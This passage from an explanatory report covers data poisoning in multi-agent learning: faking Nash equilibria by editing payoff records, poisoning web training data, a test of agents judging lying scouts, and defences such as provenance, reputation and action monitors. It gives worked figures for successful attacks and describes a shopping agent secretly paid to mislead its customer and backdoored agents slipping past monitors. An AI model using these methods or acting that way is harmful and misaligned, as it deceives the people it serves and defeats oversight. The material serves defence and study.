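An attacker does not always need a dominant action. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) showed how to alter the record of a two-player zero-sum game so that a chosen pair of strategies looks like its only Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, changing one payoff is enough. Player 1 loses 1 when it shows heads and player 2 shows tails. If the attacker changes this loss in the record to a win of 1.1, heads looks best for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then expects to lose 1.1 by showing tails against heads and only 1 by showing heads, so it shows heads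 as well.

Player 2 now loses 1 in every round of a game in which it could average zero. Further play does not correct the mistake, because player 2 expects exactly this loss and never plays tails, so the attacker has created a self-confirming equilibrium. Playing tails once would expose the false entry, which is one reason for an agent to keep experimenting after it has learned from somebody else's data.

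The attacker also needs a model of its victims, but an approximate one is enough if the attacker makes larger changes to the record. It considers every game the learners might find plausible after reading the altered record, and makes its target the only equilibrium in each. If the learners may misjudge any payoff by up to 0.3, the false payoff in matching pennies must be more than 0.6 above the true payoff of 1 for matching heads, so the attacker would have to change −1 to more than 1.6 instead of 1.1.

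These results are mathematical and assume that the attacker can edit the shared record. The 2022 method also needs the record to include every combination of actions, because changing the recorded rewards cannot control what every learner will assume about a missing combination.

### Open incentives and covert changes

Paying or fining agents can have the same effect on their behavior as altering the recorded rewards they learn from. Suppose a regulator announces a fine of 1.1 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The players then act on the same payoffs as players who learn from the altered record, and both groups cooperate. But players who face a real fine have a correct model, and they would make the same choice if they knew everything about the scheme. In a single round, players who learned from an altered record would go back to defecting if they discovered the change.

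The 2022 paper similarly distinguishes its attacker from a mechanism designer, who sets the rules of a game to bring about a particular outcome. The attacker changes only the data from which the players infer the game.

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), a third party modifies a game's payoffs, and the players learn the exact new payoffs. Their models of the payoffs are therefore right, but the change may not be in their interest, because the third party may want either to make an unfair game fair or to favour one player. The mathematics is the same for both aims. In a two-player zero-sum game with one round, the third party can install any equilibrium in which both players randomise among the same number of actions, provided the target value lies within the limits on payoffs. Players may find a modified game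 less suspicious if its equilibrium involves randomising, as most games' equilibria do.

Open payments can also backfire on the party that offers them. Manheim mentions "Cobra effects", named after a story in which a bounty on cobras led people to breed them. A payment may also be known to the agent that receives it but hidden from the person the agent works for. If a seller secretly pays a shopping agent to recommend its product, the agent has a correct model of its own reward, but the customer has a wrong model of the agent.

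### When to believe a lone source

Agents that rely on one another's reports must decide which reports to believe. In one 2026 test of this with Claude models, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported overlapping parts of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could notice when the liar contradicted the others.

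More frequent lying affected the newer models less. Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. A scout that seldom lies is harder to identify as a liar. If it lies in one out of five reports that others can check, it has an 11 per cent chance of getting through ten such reports without a contradiction, compared with about 0.1 per cent if it lies half the time.

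The second test was the group decision described earlier, in which Mythos 5 groups usually found the better option and groups of other models usually did not. It required the opposite response, because members had to volunteer decisive facts that only they knew, and the others had to believe them despite an apparent consensus to the contrary.

More suspicion helps in the first test and hurts in the second. Suppose the evidence that several agents confirm favours one option by 3 points, and a report from a single agent favours the other by 5. An agent that multiplies uncorroborated reports by a trust level t follows the lone report when 5t > 3, or t > 0.6. So t should be below 0.6 if the lone reporter is lying and above 0.6 if it alone knows the truth. No fixed level of trust works in both cases. A median has the same weakness, because it disregards outliers whether they are correct or false.

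An agent can do better if its trust depends on the source. If one source has been right in 95 per cent of the reports that others could check, and another in half of them, the agent can set t at 0.95 for the first and 0.5 for the second. It then believes the first source and ignores the second. The scout test gave agents time to build such a record, but the group decision was a single choice. Anthropic notes that people have institutions for deciding whom to trust, including market reputations and courts that discount testimony from interested parties, while agents usually meet with no reputation to lose.

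Mythos 5 did best in the group decisions and also performed well against the lying scout, so a capable model can judge reports by more than a general level of trust. Its results do not show how it would perform against a liar that adapts, because the scouts followed a script.

### Which defences work against which channel

Robust estimates such as the median work best against a few extreme false reports. They help much less when the false reports are numerous and plausible, or when the learner needs to know about a rare situation where most of the evidence is false. In the politeness example, a median over all 10,000 comparisons would not detect the 100 swapped labels.

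Provenance records, which show where data came from and who has changed it, let a learner give less weight to unknown sources. Numbered records can also reveal missing reports. But a record of origin does not show that a report is true, since a trusted source may itself have been deceived. The huge collections of web text on which language models train are also hard to screen. If an attack fails with 100 planted documents but succeeds with 250, a filter that removes 60 per cent of the 250 defeats it. Against 2,500 documents, the filter would have to remove 96 per cent.

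Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker must commit to its false documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. In Go, by contrast, attackers could study the finished program before attacking it. Inspection helps only if the defender knows what to look for.

Tracking sources' reputations helps agents that deal with one another repeatedly. But a patient liar can earn trust with true reports and then exploit it with one valuable lie, just as a poker player can play predictably at first to bait an opponent. Reputation also depends on stable identities, because otherwise a source with a bad name can return under a new one. Hammond and colleagues call for secure protocols for interacting and establishing trust.

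The most direct way to protect rewards is to compute and store them where no other agent can alter them, and to keep an independent record of what happened. In the matching pennies example, recalculating the payoffs from the recorded moves would immediately expose the false 1.1. Manheim adds that an intruder that can only read a system may learn enough to attack it in other ways, so preventing changes to the reward is not enough.

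Recalculating the reward does not work when it is somebody's judgement. Suppose an auditor asks new raters to repeat 200 of the 10,000 politeness comparisons, chosen at random. Only about two will have swapped labels, and these would be hard to notice because honest raters who each prefer politeness 80 per cent of the time will disagree on about 64. Checking each topic separately would reveal the swaps only if the auditor divides the comparisons in a way that isolates the affected topic. The 2022 paper reported no known defences against poisoned rewards in offline multi-agent learning.

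Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A backdoored agent must eventually issue its harmful command, and a monitor can block the command or ask a person to approve it. This works when the action looks dangerous, but an agent that has learned a false delivery time will place an ordinary order with the wrong supplier, and a monitor that checks only the order will let it through.
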